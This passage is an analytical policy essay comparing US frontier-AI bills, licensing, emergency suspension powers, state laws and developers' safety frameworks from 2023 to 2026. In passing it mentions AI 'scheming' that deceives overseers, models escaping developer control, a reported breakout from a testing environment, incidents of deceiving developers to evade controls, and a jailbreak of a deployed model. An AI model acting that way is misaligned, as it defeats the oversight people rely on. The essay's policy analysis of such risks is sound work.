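- details of its training and architecture.

This access would allow much better tests than conversing with the finished product. Testers with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and train it further, as a thief would, to find out what it can do. But the Energy Department would then hold copies of the country's most valuable and dangerous models, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them. Adding one would be safer than relying on the department's experience with nuclear secrets.

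The program would offer standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming", in which a system deceives the people in charge of it. It also covers serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labor market. Testers would try to break a model's safeguards with at least the skill expected of real attackers, and the developer would get a formal report on the risks found.

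This list is far longer than the one in S. 5616, which forbids tests for anything except weapons and hacking. Some items on this list are too vague to test. A loss-of-control scenario includes any case in which a system "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that wrote 300 words after a designer told it to write 200 would technically qualify. Laboratory tests also cannot measure a model's effect on the labor market, because that depends on how many employers buy the model.

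The penalty for refusing to participate, withholding material or deploying a system while out of compliance is at least $1 million a day. S. 5616 used the same figure as a maximum. The minimum is the same for companies of all sizes, so it would be a small cost for the largest developers but would bankrupt a ten-person firm that had substantially modified a published model.

The bill sets no start date for the duty to participate, so the duty would presumably begin on enactment, up to 90 days before there was a program to join. A court would be unlikely to punish a company for not participating before the program existed, but adding a start date would remove the doubt.

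The end of the bill returns to licensing, requiring the Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment. The plan would include recommendations on standards, certification and "licensing requirements", monitoring of AI hardware, and whether to create a new agency. It would also set out options for dealing with superintelligence, and the program would have to consider nationalization as one of them. If the program took its full 90 days to open, officials would have at most 270 days of test results for the first plan, which they would then update every year.

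The sequence makes sense if the main obstacle to licensing is that nobody knows what the license should require. CSET raised roughly that objection two years earlier. But Congress would still have to vote on whatever the Secretary recommended, and the program's tests would not bind anyone in the meantime.

### Where compulsory testing works like a license

The bill bars deployment by a developer that is not participating or has not handed over what the department requested, but it does not require the tests to be finished first. A developer that joined and answered every request could therefore release its model before anyone had tested it. Biometric Update slightly overstated the requirement when it described the bill as forcing developers to submit models for testing before they reach the market.

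The developer could also release the model after a bad result. If the formal report found that the model gave beginners real help with nerve gas, the department could recommend safeguards but would have no power under the act to require them. S. 5616, by contrast, lets officials block a release based on an evaluation, but the developer runs that evaluation itself. Combining the two bills would give officials independent results and the power to act on them.

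The 2025 act has the same effect as a licensing requirement for a developer that refuses to cooperate, because its model cannot lawfully go on sale. The act could also work that way for a cooperative developer. The department may request any material "necessary to carry out the program", and the bill doesn't limit the number of requests or the time it can take to review the answers. Suppose a company hands over its weights and a summary of its training data, and an official replies that the summary is not enough. The company could release the model and argue later that it had complied, but if a court disagreed, it would owe at least $30 million for a 30-day month. Its lawyers would probably advise it to wait for a letter confirming compliance, which would in effect be a license.

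Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) similarly concluded that, although the bill gives the department no formal authority to regulate developers, its duty to provide information, backed by a penalty, is a "de facto regulatory scheme" that is certain to grow into active regulation. "Certain" is too strong, since the program would end after seven years unless Congress made it permanent. *Review* also notes that the bill provides no new funding. With few testers and many models, the department would either test superficially or keep companies waiting, and a request left unanswered for months would hold up a cautious company as effectively as a refusal.

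The current text neither keeps testing separate from permission nor sets out how test results would affect a release. To keep them separate, Congress could require the department to make all its requests within, for example, 14 days of a developer's notice, and treat a developer that had answered them as compliant. If Congress wanted the tests to affect releases, it could instead set a waiting period and state what result would justify a prohibition.

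The bill has not progressed, but the idea reappears in a March 2026 draft AI bill from Senator Blackburn's office. The draft has a title named "Risk-based framework for AI systems", whose headings include an obligation to participate and an advanced AI evaluation program. Those headings closely match the 2025 act, and none refers to tiers of risk, despite the title's name.

### Fixed periods for access

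In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act, S. 5061, which sets a deadline for government access that the 2025 act lacks. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), a developer would have to register each frontier model and give the National Security Agency (NSA) its weights and runtime details at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The new system would include an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board based at NIST. A separate bill from Senate Democrats proposing an AI Safety Board would reportedly require access 45 days before release.

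Three weeks would let the NSA run many automated hacking tests. A laboratory study of whether a model helps beginners handle a virus would probably take longer, so three weeks suits hacking tests, the agency's specialty, better than biology tests.

Warner's bill has no compute threshold, and the text from Senator Warner's office (2026) defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit high levels of performance" at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety. This would cover the small, distilled models that compute thresholds miss. But a developer has to know what its model can do before it knows whether the law applies, and the purpose of the testing is to find that out. A developer that tested carelessly could honestly believe that its model was exempt. The phrase "could be modified" is also very broad,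 because a skilled team can add dangerous abilities to many harmless models.

Developers that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available. That minimum is trivial for the largest developers, so the fine would deter them only if courts went well above it. PolicyRisk's summary lists no power to block a release, so the NSA, much like the Energy Department, would have the weights and test results but no authority under the bill to keep the model off the market.

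The House's Frontier Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Defying the order would carry civil or criminal penalties. The word "imminent" would make the power hard to use against a model whose danger was a year or two away, such as one that would let a group slowly develop a weapon. The AI Kill Switch Act, a related proposal from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain ways to shut their systems down. Without them, a developer might be unable to obey an order to suspend a deployed model.

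### The Senate negotiators' draft

The draft bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating in September 2026 would combine a general duty with a power to block releases. According to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of September 11, developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harming others. Courts usually apply this duty when someone sues after an injury, but the draft would require companies to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

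A few days later, Reuters reported how the government might check compliance. The Secretary of Commerce could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Reuters could not find out what would count as "reasonable". A vague standard is normal for a duty that courts develop over decades. It is a bigger problem when an official can use it to stop an imminent product launch, because neither the company nor the official would have decided cases to go by.

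The negotiators also wanted to let the government block certain models it judged unsafe, and to let companies challenge such a decision in federal court. A company that heard nothing from the government could presumably release its model, so the draft would have created a power to block releases rather than a licensing requirement. The bill would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

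Stan said the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Who runs the tests affects how useful the power to block would be, since an official who has only the company's own results will rarely have grounds to overrule the company.

Another open question was who would have to go to court. Suppose the Commerce Department decides on June 1 that a model due out on June 10 could help someone shut down a power grid, and a judge needs three weeks to rule. If the department can block the release itself and the company has to sue, the model stays off the market at least until June 22. If the department must persuade a judge first, the company can release the model on June 10 unless the judge grants a temporary order sooner. Those 12 days might do little damage if the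 model is hosted, but if the company publishes the weights, a ruling on June 22 would come too late to keep people from downloading them.

Baker Botts reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment did not affect their independence, and that no other federal agency could order a release stopped. Anthropic has an obvious interest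 in that last provision after its experience with the government in June. The damage thresholds are hard to apply to a model that nobody has used yet, because cautious and optimistic forecasts could differ by a factor of a hundred.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a compromise on timing. In an emergency, senior officials named in the statute could immediately halt a model's development, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force during an expedited hearing but lapse if the court took too long. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. In the power grid example, the department could stop the release on June 9 and would have until June 12 to file its case. This approach handles open weights better than Anthropic's draft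 does, and it gives a company a hearing sooner than a rule that requires the company to sue.

| Proposal | Government access before release | Power to stop a release | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | Audit of license applicants | Presumably, by refusing a license | Not specified |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Code, data and weights on request; no fixed period | Only over a developer that does not cooperate | Not specified |
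| Secure A.I. Development Act, 2026 | Weights to the NSA 21 days before | None in the published summary | Not in the published summary |
| Senate negotiators' draft, 2026 | Government auditors; timing not public | Yes, for certain unsafe models | Company can challenge the decision |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Regular review by outside evaluators | Only through a judge | Government must ask first |
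| ARI's blueprint, 2026 | Continuous government examination | Yes, in an emergency | Government must ask within 72 hours |

The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and produced no bill before the election. On October 7, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write standards for systems capable of catastrophic harm, and independent audits would verify that developers met federal safeguards before they released covered models. If a developer could not release a model until it passed the audit, the auditor would in effect be granting a license. In November, Cruz hoped the parties would agree on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's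 *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.

### Clearance without a statute

In August, ARI claimed that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing" releases on unspecified criteria. The claim supports ARI's own goal of having Congress require published standards. Two episodes in June 2026 provide better evidence that the criteria were unspecified than that the administration regularly prevented releases.

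The administration's official policy was voluntary. Early that month, President Trump signed an executive order on early access. Developers could offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* also describes the order as a request for early access. Neither article mentions a power to block a release.

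On June 12 the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls. It ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. National Law Review's law firm article *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that this avoided having to sort users by nationality, and calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

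Export control is a licensing system. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), citing the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research group, reports that any foreign person would have needed a license from the department's export bureau to use either model. The United States therefore required a license for a frontier model for 18 days, under export control law rather than an AI licensing bill.

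Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic was defending its product, so readers should treat its assessment of the danger with caution, but a US official confirmed the directive. The government's reason for lifting it was not much more informative. In a June 30 letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, "diversion" means that a product reaches someone who shouldn't have it, and the phrase does not explain what had changed since June 12.

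*US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that access would begin to return on July 1. Fable 5 came back for general customers, and Mythos 5 only for vetted American organizations. This resembled the release tiers of the April 2024 framework, although Anthropic had already restricted Mythos 5 to a limited group before the order.

In the second case, OpenAI said on June 26 that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and starting with a small group of vetted partners. Its announcement said only that it had shared the partners' details with the government. But Sam Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to an article in The Information cited in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal,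 2026). Altman also complained publicly about "the government picking the customers", which supports what he reportedly told staff.

IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed* noted that nobody had publicly explained which customers would qualify or how officials would decide. OpenAI said it was still working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so officials were approving customers before they had finished designing it.

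ARI was therefore right about the criteria, but "regularly preventing" is harder to justify from these cases. Fable 5 was already on sale when the government acted, and the order formally covered only foreigners. OpenAI agreed to a request, though it might not have felt free to refuse after just watching the government shut off a competitor's models. Other interventions may have stayed private, which is a risk of informal clearance, but two documented cases in one month do not establish a regular practice.

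Under a statute, companies would know what officials are looking for. Without published criteria, a developer cannot check its model against the government's standards and fix problems before launch, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government treats companies alike. When the June 12 order was issued, Anthropic was in court with the administration because the Defense Secretary had labeled the company a supply chain risk in March. A reader of the order cannot rule out that this dispute influenced it. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence that officials were worried about the models and not just about one company, but written reasons for each decision would be much better evidence.

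A customer, such as a hospital or bank, that the government left off the GPT-5.6 list would not know whether it had failed a test, missed a deadline or never come up for consideration. Congress could pass a statute that requires a decision within a fixed time and lets the applicant appeal.

Congress would have trouble matching the speed of informal clearance. Officials responded to a suspected jailbreak without waiting for a rule, and if the danger had been serious, speed would have mattered more than a well-argued order. Trump said in September that existing authorities already gave the government adequate tools, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes the accord he signed with the heads of AI companies that month as voluntary. But a power to act quickly can come with a duty to justify the action soon afterwards. Under ARI's emergency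 rule, an order issued at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12 would have lapsed at the same time on Monday unless the government had asked a court to extend it, and the extension would have required substantial evidence of severe harm.

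## Duties that rise by tier without a license

Congress can make duties stricter for riskier systems without requiring anyone to get permission. Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill of this kind in November 2023. In September 2026, they were negotiating a power to block releases.

### Two classes, sorted by use

The *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (S. 3312) reached the full Senate on December 18, 2024, after the Commerce Committee had rewritten it entirely. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

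S. 3312 classifies systems by their use, not by compute or test scores. A high-impact system makes, or largely takes over, a decision about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, government services or insurance. A critical-impact system makes or assists decisions in the analysis of biometric data (such as face scans) without consent, the direct management of critical infrastructure (such as power and water), or criminal justice. In both classes, the use must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate people's legal rights.

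Most duties fall on the deployer, the company that operates the system or adapts it for others. The deployer of a high-impact system would send the Secretary of Commerce a transparency report before launch and every year after that. The report would describe the system's purpose, how the company measures the system's risks, and what resources it devotes to them. A company that already follows another federal agency's rules on managing these risks would count as compliant.

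The deployer of a critical-impact system would have to assess its risks at least 30 days before launch and at least every two years after that. It would have 90 days after each assessment to report it to the Secretary. A company that finished its first assessment exactly 30 days before launch could therefore report it 60 days after launch. The Secretary could ask questions about the report but could not prohibit the system based on the report or the answers.

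The Secretary would also write testing standards, and deployers of critical-impact systems would certify their own compliance. Once a standard covered a topic, a deployer would no longer have to answer the Secretary's questions about it. Officials would therefore see less of a company's evidence once they began relying on its self-certification.

The maximum fine would be $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater. If a company broke the law intentionally, the Secretary could ban it from deploying the system. A company that honestly reported an alarming result would have broken no rule, so its system could stay on the market. Once standards existed, the Secretary might be able to ban such a system, because knowingly deploying a system that performed below a required level would violate the act. But the Secretary would have a year to plan the certification program and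 three more to carry it out, so a ban on these grounds could be years away.

### The missing general-purpose models

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) called S. 3312 the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, but also listed serious gaps in the bill.

One objection was that the bill left out general-purpose models. The Institute wanted every model more capable than GPT-4 to count as critical-impact, because such models have many uses and can develop abilities nobody trained them to have. Under the bill, a chatbot belongs to neither class until somebody uses it for a listed purpose, such as helping to run a water plant.

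The Institute's other main objection was to companies "grading their own homework". It accepted self-certification as a way to start quickly, but pointed out that nobody relies on it for airplanes. It thought three years was long enough to design an independent check. It also wanted the Secretary to be able to ban a system based on an assessment's findings, and fines to rise with revenue, since a $300,000 fine was 0.00014% of Microsoft's annual revenue.

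The definitions are also partly circular. A system is covered only if its use poses a significant risk or violates rights, but the assessment is supposed to determine whether it does. A company that expected no problem could conclude that it had no duty to do the assessment. The Institute proposed presuming that any system used for these critical functions is risky.

The committee's rewrite fixed some smaller problems. The original bill defined a significant risk as a combination of severity, intensity, probability and duration, which could have excluded a rare disaster. In the new text, severe harm alone is enough. A new section also makes a company that both builds and deploys a system responsible for both roles. The committee did not extend the bill to general-purpose models, require outside assessment or add a ban based on an assessment.

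Some of the Institute's requests were larger than the "relatively minor amendments" it called them. The bill's assessments mostly describe how a company manages risk, which suits hiring software better than a model that might help someone make a weapon. Covering frontier models properly would have required new tests and a decision about what results were unacceptable.

### From the Great American AI Act to the Frontier Act

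The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act takes a different approach, sorting developers by compute and company size. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft on June 4, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists provisions on layoffs, school curricula and data center cooling as well as frontier models.

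The Frontier Act, H.R. 9925, followed on July 23. It turned one part of the draft into legislative text, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. In a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, cosponsor Rep. Scott Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill. The rules for frontier developers changed considerably in the seven weeks between the draft and the bill.

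| | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest class | Over 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue | Over 10^26 operations |
| Higher classes | One, above $500 million in revenue | Two, by revenue and AI spending |
| Outside review | Licensed auditor for every large developer | Ordinary auditor for large developers; licensed one as well for very large developers |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
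| Power to suspend a model | None in the official summary | Secretary of Commerce |
| Limits on state AI laws | Broader; expire after three years | Narrower; no expiry date |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The bill is stricter than the draft in most respects, and none of it expires. The sponsors added incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, a category that the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had found missing from the draft. But dropping the protection for whistleblowers is a step back, because employees may be the first to know that a company is ignoring its own safety rules.

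In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two House committees, both on July 23. By November, Trahan was reportedly reworking the text, so its details may change.

### Three classes of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including that of affiliated companies. Developers in each class also have the duties of the classes below it.

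| Class | Who belongs to it | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each release; report serious incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; get a yearly audit; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months; register |
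| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed organization to assess its safeguards continually |

Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day, except for registration, where the fine is $10,000 a day.

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a class. A laboratory that raised $5 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold nothing would stay in the lowest class, with no duty to write a safety framework. A test based on spending alone would cover such a laboratory, and spending is a better guide to what a laboratory can build.

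Under the registration rule, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file. This differs from licensing because the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe $3.65 million.

Under the Frontier Act, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute and financial thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill instead favors stricter thresholds. As algorithms improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Those developers would have no duties under the Frontier Act unless Congress amended it.

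### What the auditors would check

A large developer's yearly audit checks whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework promised one test a year for biological risks, the auditor would confirm that the test took place. At a very large developer, a licensed organization would also judge whether one test a year was enough. The developer would have to give the organization unredacted records and access to staff and systems, and the organization would report to the Under Secretary at least every six months.

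The organization would be immune from most lawsuits over a disaster involving a model it had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and only if they could prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. The main sanction for careless work would be the loss of its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the organization had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organization had warned of the problem and the developer had failed to act.

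The standard for adequate safeguards is lenient. Safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits a year and has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $20 billion. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so the model would easily meet the standard, even without a $1 million filter that could remove most of the danger. A better rule would also require the developer to take every precaution that is worth its cost.

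The bill doesn't directly require a developer to make the corrections its assessor recommends. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do, and the assessor must give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The Under Secretary might be able to require corrections through regulations, because the bill calls for rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears in a list of rules for licensing assessors and may apply only to them.

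The government has a stronger case if a company breaks its own framework. The Attorney General could then ask a court for an injunction as well as a fine. The court could hold a company to a promise not to release a model without a certain safeguard, which gives companies a reason to promise little. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks are meant to prevent this, and whether they do depends on how demanding they are.

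### The power to suspend a model

The Secretary of Commerce's power to act against an "imminent catastrophic risk" would cover a frontier model's development, release and internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

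The bill defines the phrase containing "imminent" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so the risk must exist or be near, but the harm could come later. A court might still give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, which would exclude dangers that develop slowly, so Congress should make its intention clearer.

Suppose the Secretary issues a provisional order on June 1. The company has until June 11 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on July 11. The provisional order lapses on July 16 unless the Secretary makes a written finding and issues a final order. A final order lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it with a new finding each time.

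No court could review the order until it became final, except on constitutional claims. A company could lose more than six weeks of sales before a judge considered whether the Secretary had good reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal would make the government go to court within 72 hours, which protects companies better against a mistaken order, but the House bill gives officials more time to gather evidence about a danger that is hard to measure.

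Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. The order would also cover later versions of the model and, in many cases, new models trained on its outputs. The power to issue these orders doesn't vary by class, so it would also cover a frontier developer with no revenue.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not have prevented the export order against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials spoke of "diversion risks" when they lifted that order, and they could argue that the limit doesn't cover orders based on a different kind of risk.

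The power covers internal use, which a license for release would not. Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, said in the same press release that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Under the bill, a developer would have 72 hours to report such an incident if it amounted to a loss of control.

### The state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 set two tiers of duties but require no license. All three start at 10^26 operations and add duties for developers with high revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. Developers above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and notify the state of serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Those with high revenue must also publish a safety framework. Penalties go up to $1 million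 per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in the other two states. Illinois also requires independent audits but does not license the auditors. The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the Forum wrote its comparison. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the federal Frontier Act, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the Illinois bill among the state statutes the Act is meant to displace. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

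### One large developer and one small one

Suppose a company with $30 billion in revenue and $40 billion in AI spending over the past three years has finished training a general chatbot with 5×10^26 operations. Its tests show that the chatbot could give a beginner real help with nerve gas, and that its filters stop most but not all such requests. A second company has 12 employees and sells software that uses a small language model to reject or accept job applicants.

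Under S. 3312, only the small company might have to file anything. Its software makes employment decisions, so it would count as high-impact if it also posed a significant risk or violated applicants' rights. The company would then have to send the Secretary a report before launch, but the bill doesn't require anyone to publish it, so applicants might never see it. If the software rejected older applicants twice as often as younger ones, the Secretary could not ban it for that reason alone, though the company might be breaking age discrimination laws.

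The large company would not have to file a report, because its chatbot is not making decisions in any of the listed areas. If an electricity company used the chatbot to help control the power grid, the electricity company would have to do the risk assessment. The developer would have to tell it about the chatbot's known risks, so the electricity company might learn about the nerve gas problem before the Commerce Department did.

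The Frontier Act reverses these burdens. The small company has no duties, because its model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Its position is less clear if it fine-tunes someone else's published frontier model. The bill counts the original training run as well as later changes, but it doesn't specify whether a company that makes only the changes has "trained" a frontier model. If it has, a 12-person firm would have to publish reports and could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

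The large developer would have to publish its risk assessments, with redactions, by the time it released the chatbot. It could wait until the release itself, leaving outsiders no time to object beforehand. If its licensed assessor then found the filters inadequate, the Under Secretary and the company would receive the report on the same day. The company would have 14 days to say what it planned to do, and the assessor would have seven more to give an opinion. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

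The chatbot could stay on sale throughout. If the assessor thought the danger was imminent, it would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the chatbot. Otherwise, the company could reject the assessor's advice and keep selling, unless it had broken its own framework or new regulations required the fix.

Under the Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill, a panel would see the test results before the chatbot went on sale. The hiring software would not need a permit because its model is too small.

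| For the large developer | S. 3312 | Frontier Act | Permit under the 2024 model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public learns | Nothing that the bill requires | The safety framework, test results and audit findings, with redactions | At least whether the chatbot may be sold |
| What the government can do before release | Nothing under the bill | Suspend the model in an emergency | Refuse, or set conditions |
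| If the safeguards fall short | No duty to report or fix them | The assessor recommends changes; the Secretary can act if the risk is imminent | The company has to satisfy the panel before it can sell |

Slow or understaffed officials could keep a harmless chatbot off the market under a permit system, or leave a dangerous one on it under the Frontier Act. But the Frontier Act would give people outside the government more information. A hospital could read the assessor's findings before choosing a chatbot, and someone injured by the product could use them as evidence that the company knew its filters were weak.

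## Statutory tiers compared with developers' safety levels

The Frontier Act would hold large developers to safety frameworks that they write themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish such frameworks. Each sets out safety levels, with stronger safeguards for models that have more dangerous abilities. These levels are much like the tiers in a licensing bill, and in 2023 one advocacy group turned Anthropic's levels into a licensing proposal. The biggest difference is that a company decides for itself which level its model has reached.

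### How a developer's ladder works

Each statutory tier or developer safety level needs a capability threshold, a test for it, a safeguard that applies above it, and someone with the authority to decide.

The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Staff assess this using capability tests and other evidence. Above the threshold, Anthropic promises at least its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include filters against dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and controls against theft of the model's weights. The chief executive and the Responsible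 Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development or release goes ahead.

The policy has three other thresholds. One covers models that could replace the few world-leading specialists able to design a new chemical or biological weapon. Another covers models with enough access and autonomy, for example inside an AI company, to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. The last covers automated research, which Anthropic currently assesses only for AI research.

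Anthropic would consider the research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider the threshold met if it observed or expected a doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automation, and further acceleration seemed likely. Doubling means two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, doubling the pace would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

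OpenAI tracks three categories of ability in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025): hacking, biological and chemical abilities, and AI self-improvement. None of the four thresholds is specifically about hacking. Each category has two levels, High and Critical. A High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A Critical model could open unprecedented routes to severe harm and needs safeguards during development as well. According to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a board committee may oversee them.

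Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) is built around Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The April 2026 update added "tracked" levels below some of the critical ones and, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026), strengthened security for three types of dangerous capability. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarizes company policies, an internal body must approve a safety case (a documented argument that the risks are acceptable) before Google deploys a model broadly. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but calls the new governance section thin because the framework still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

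Test results do not always show which tier a model belongs in. Google's assessment of Gemini 4 Argon could not rule out that the model had crossed various thresholds, according to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*. A company can add safeguards as a precaution in such cases, but a statute would have to specify whether a model that might have crossed a threshold belongs in the higher tier, because that could determine whether its developer needs a license.

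### What version 3 changed about pausing

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organization GovAI. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) released on February 24, 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment.

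The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, about which it says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It keeps two conditional promises to delay, both of which apply to models that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
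- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good.

If a competitor were three months behind, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic's lead would be too short and the competitor's safeguards too weak. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still choose to pause, but the company has not promised to.

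The company calls this a collective action problem. If a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a reason to doubt voluntary pauses, but it is also one of the better arguments for licensing, since a license would bind careless competitors too. Critics have objected to the change, including the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who included it in a list of grievances against Anthropic that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, answered with a list of costly decisions Anthropic had made for safety, including a delay to Mythos.

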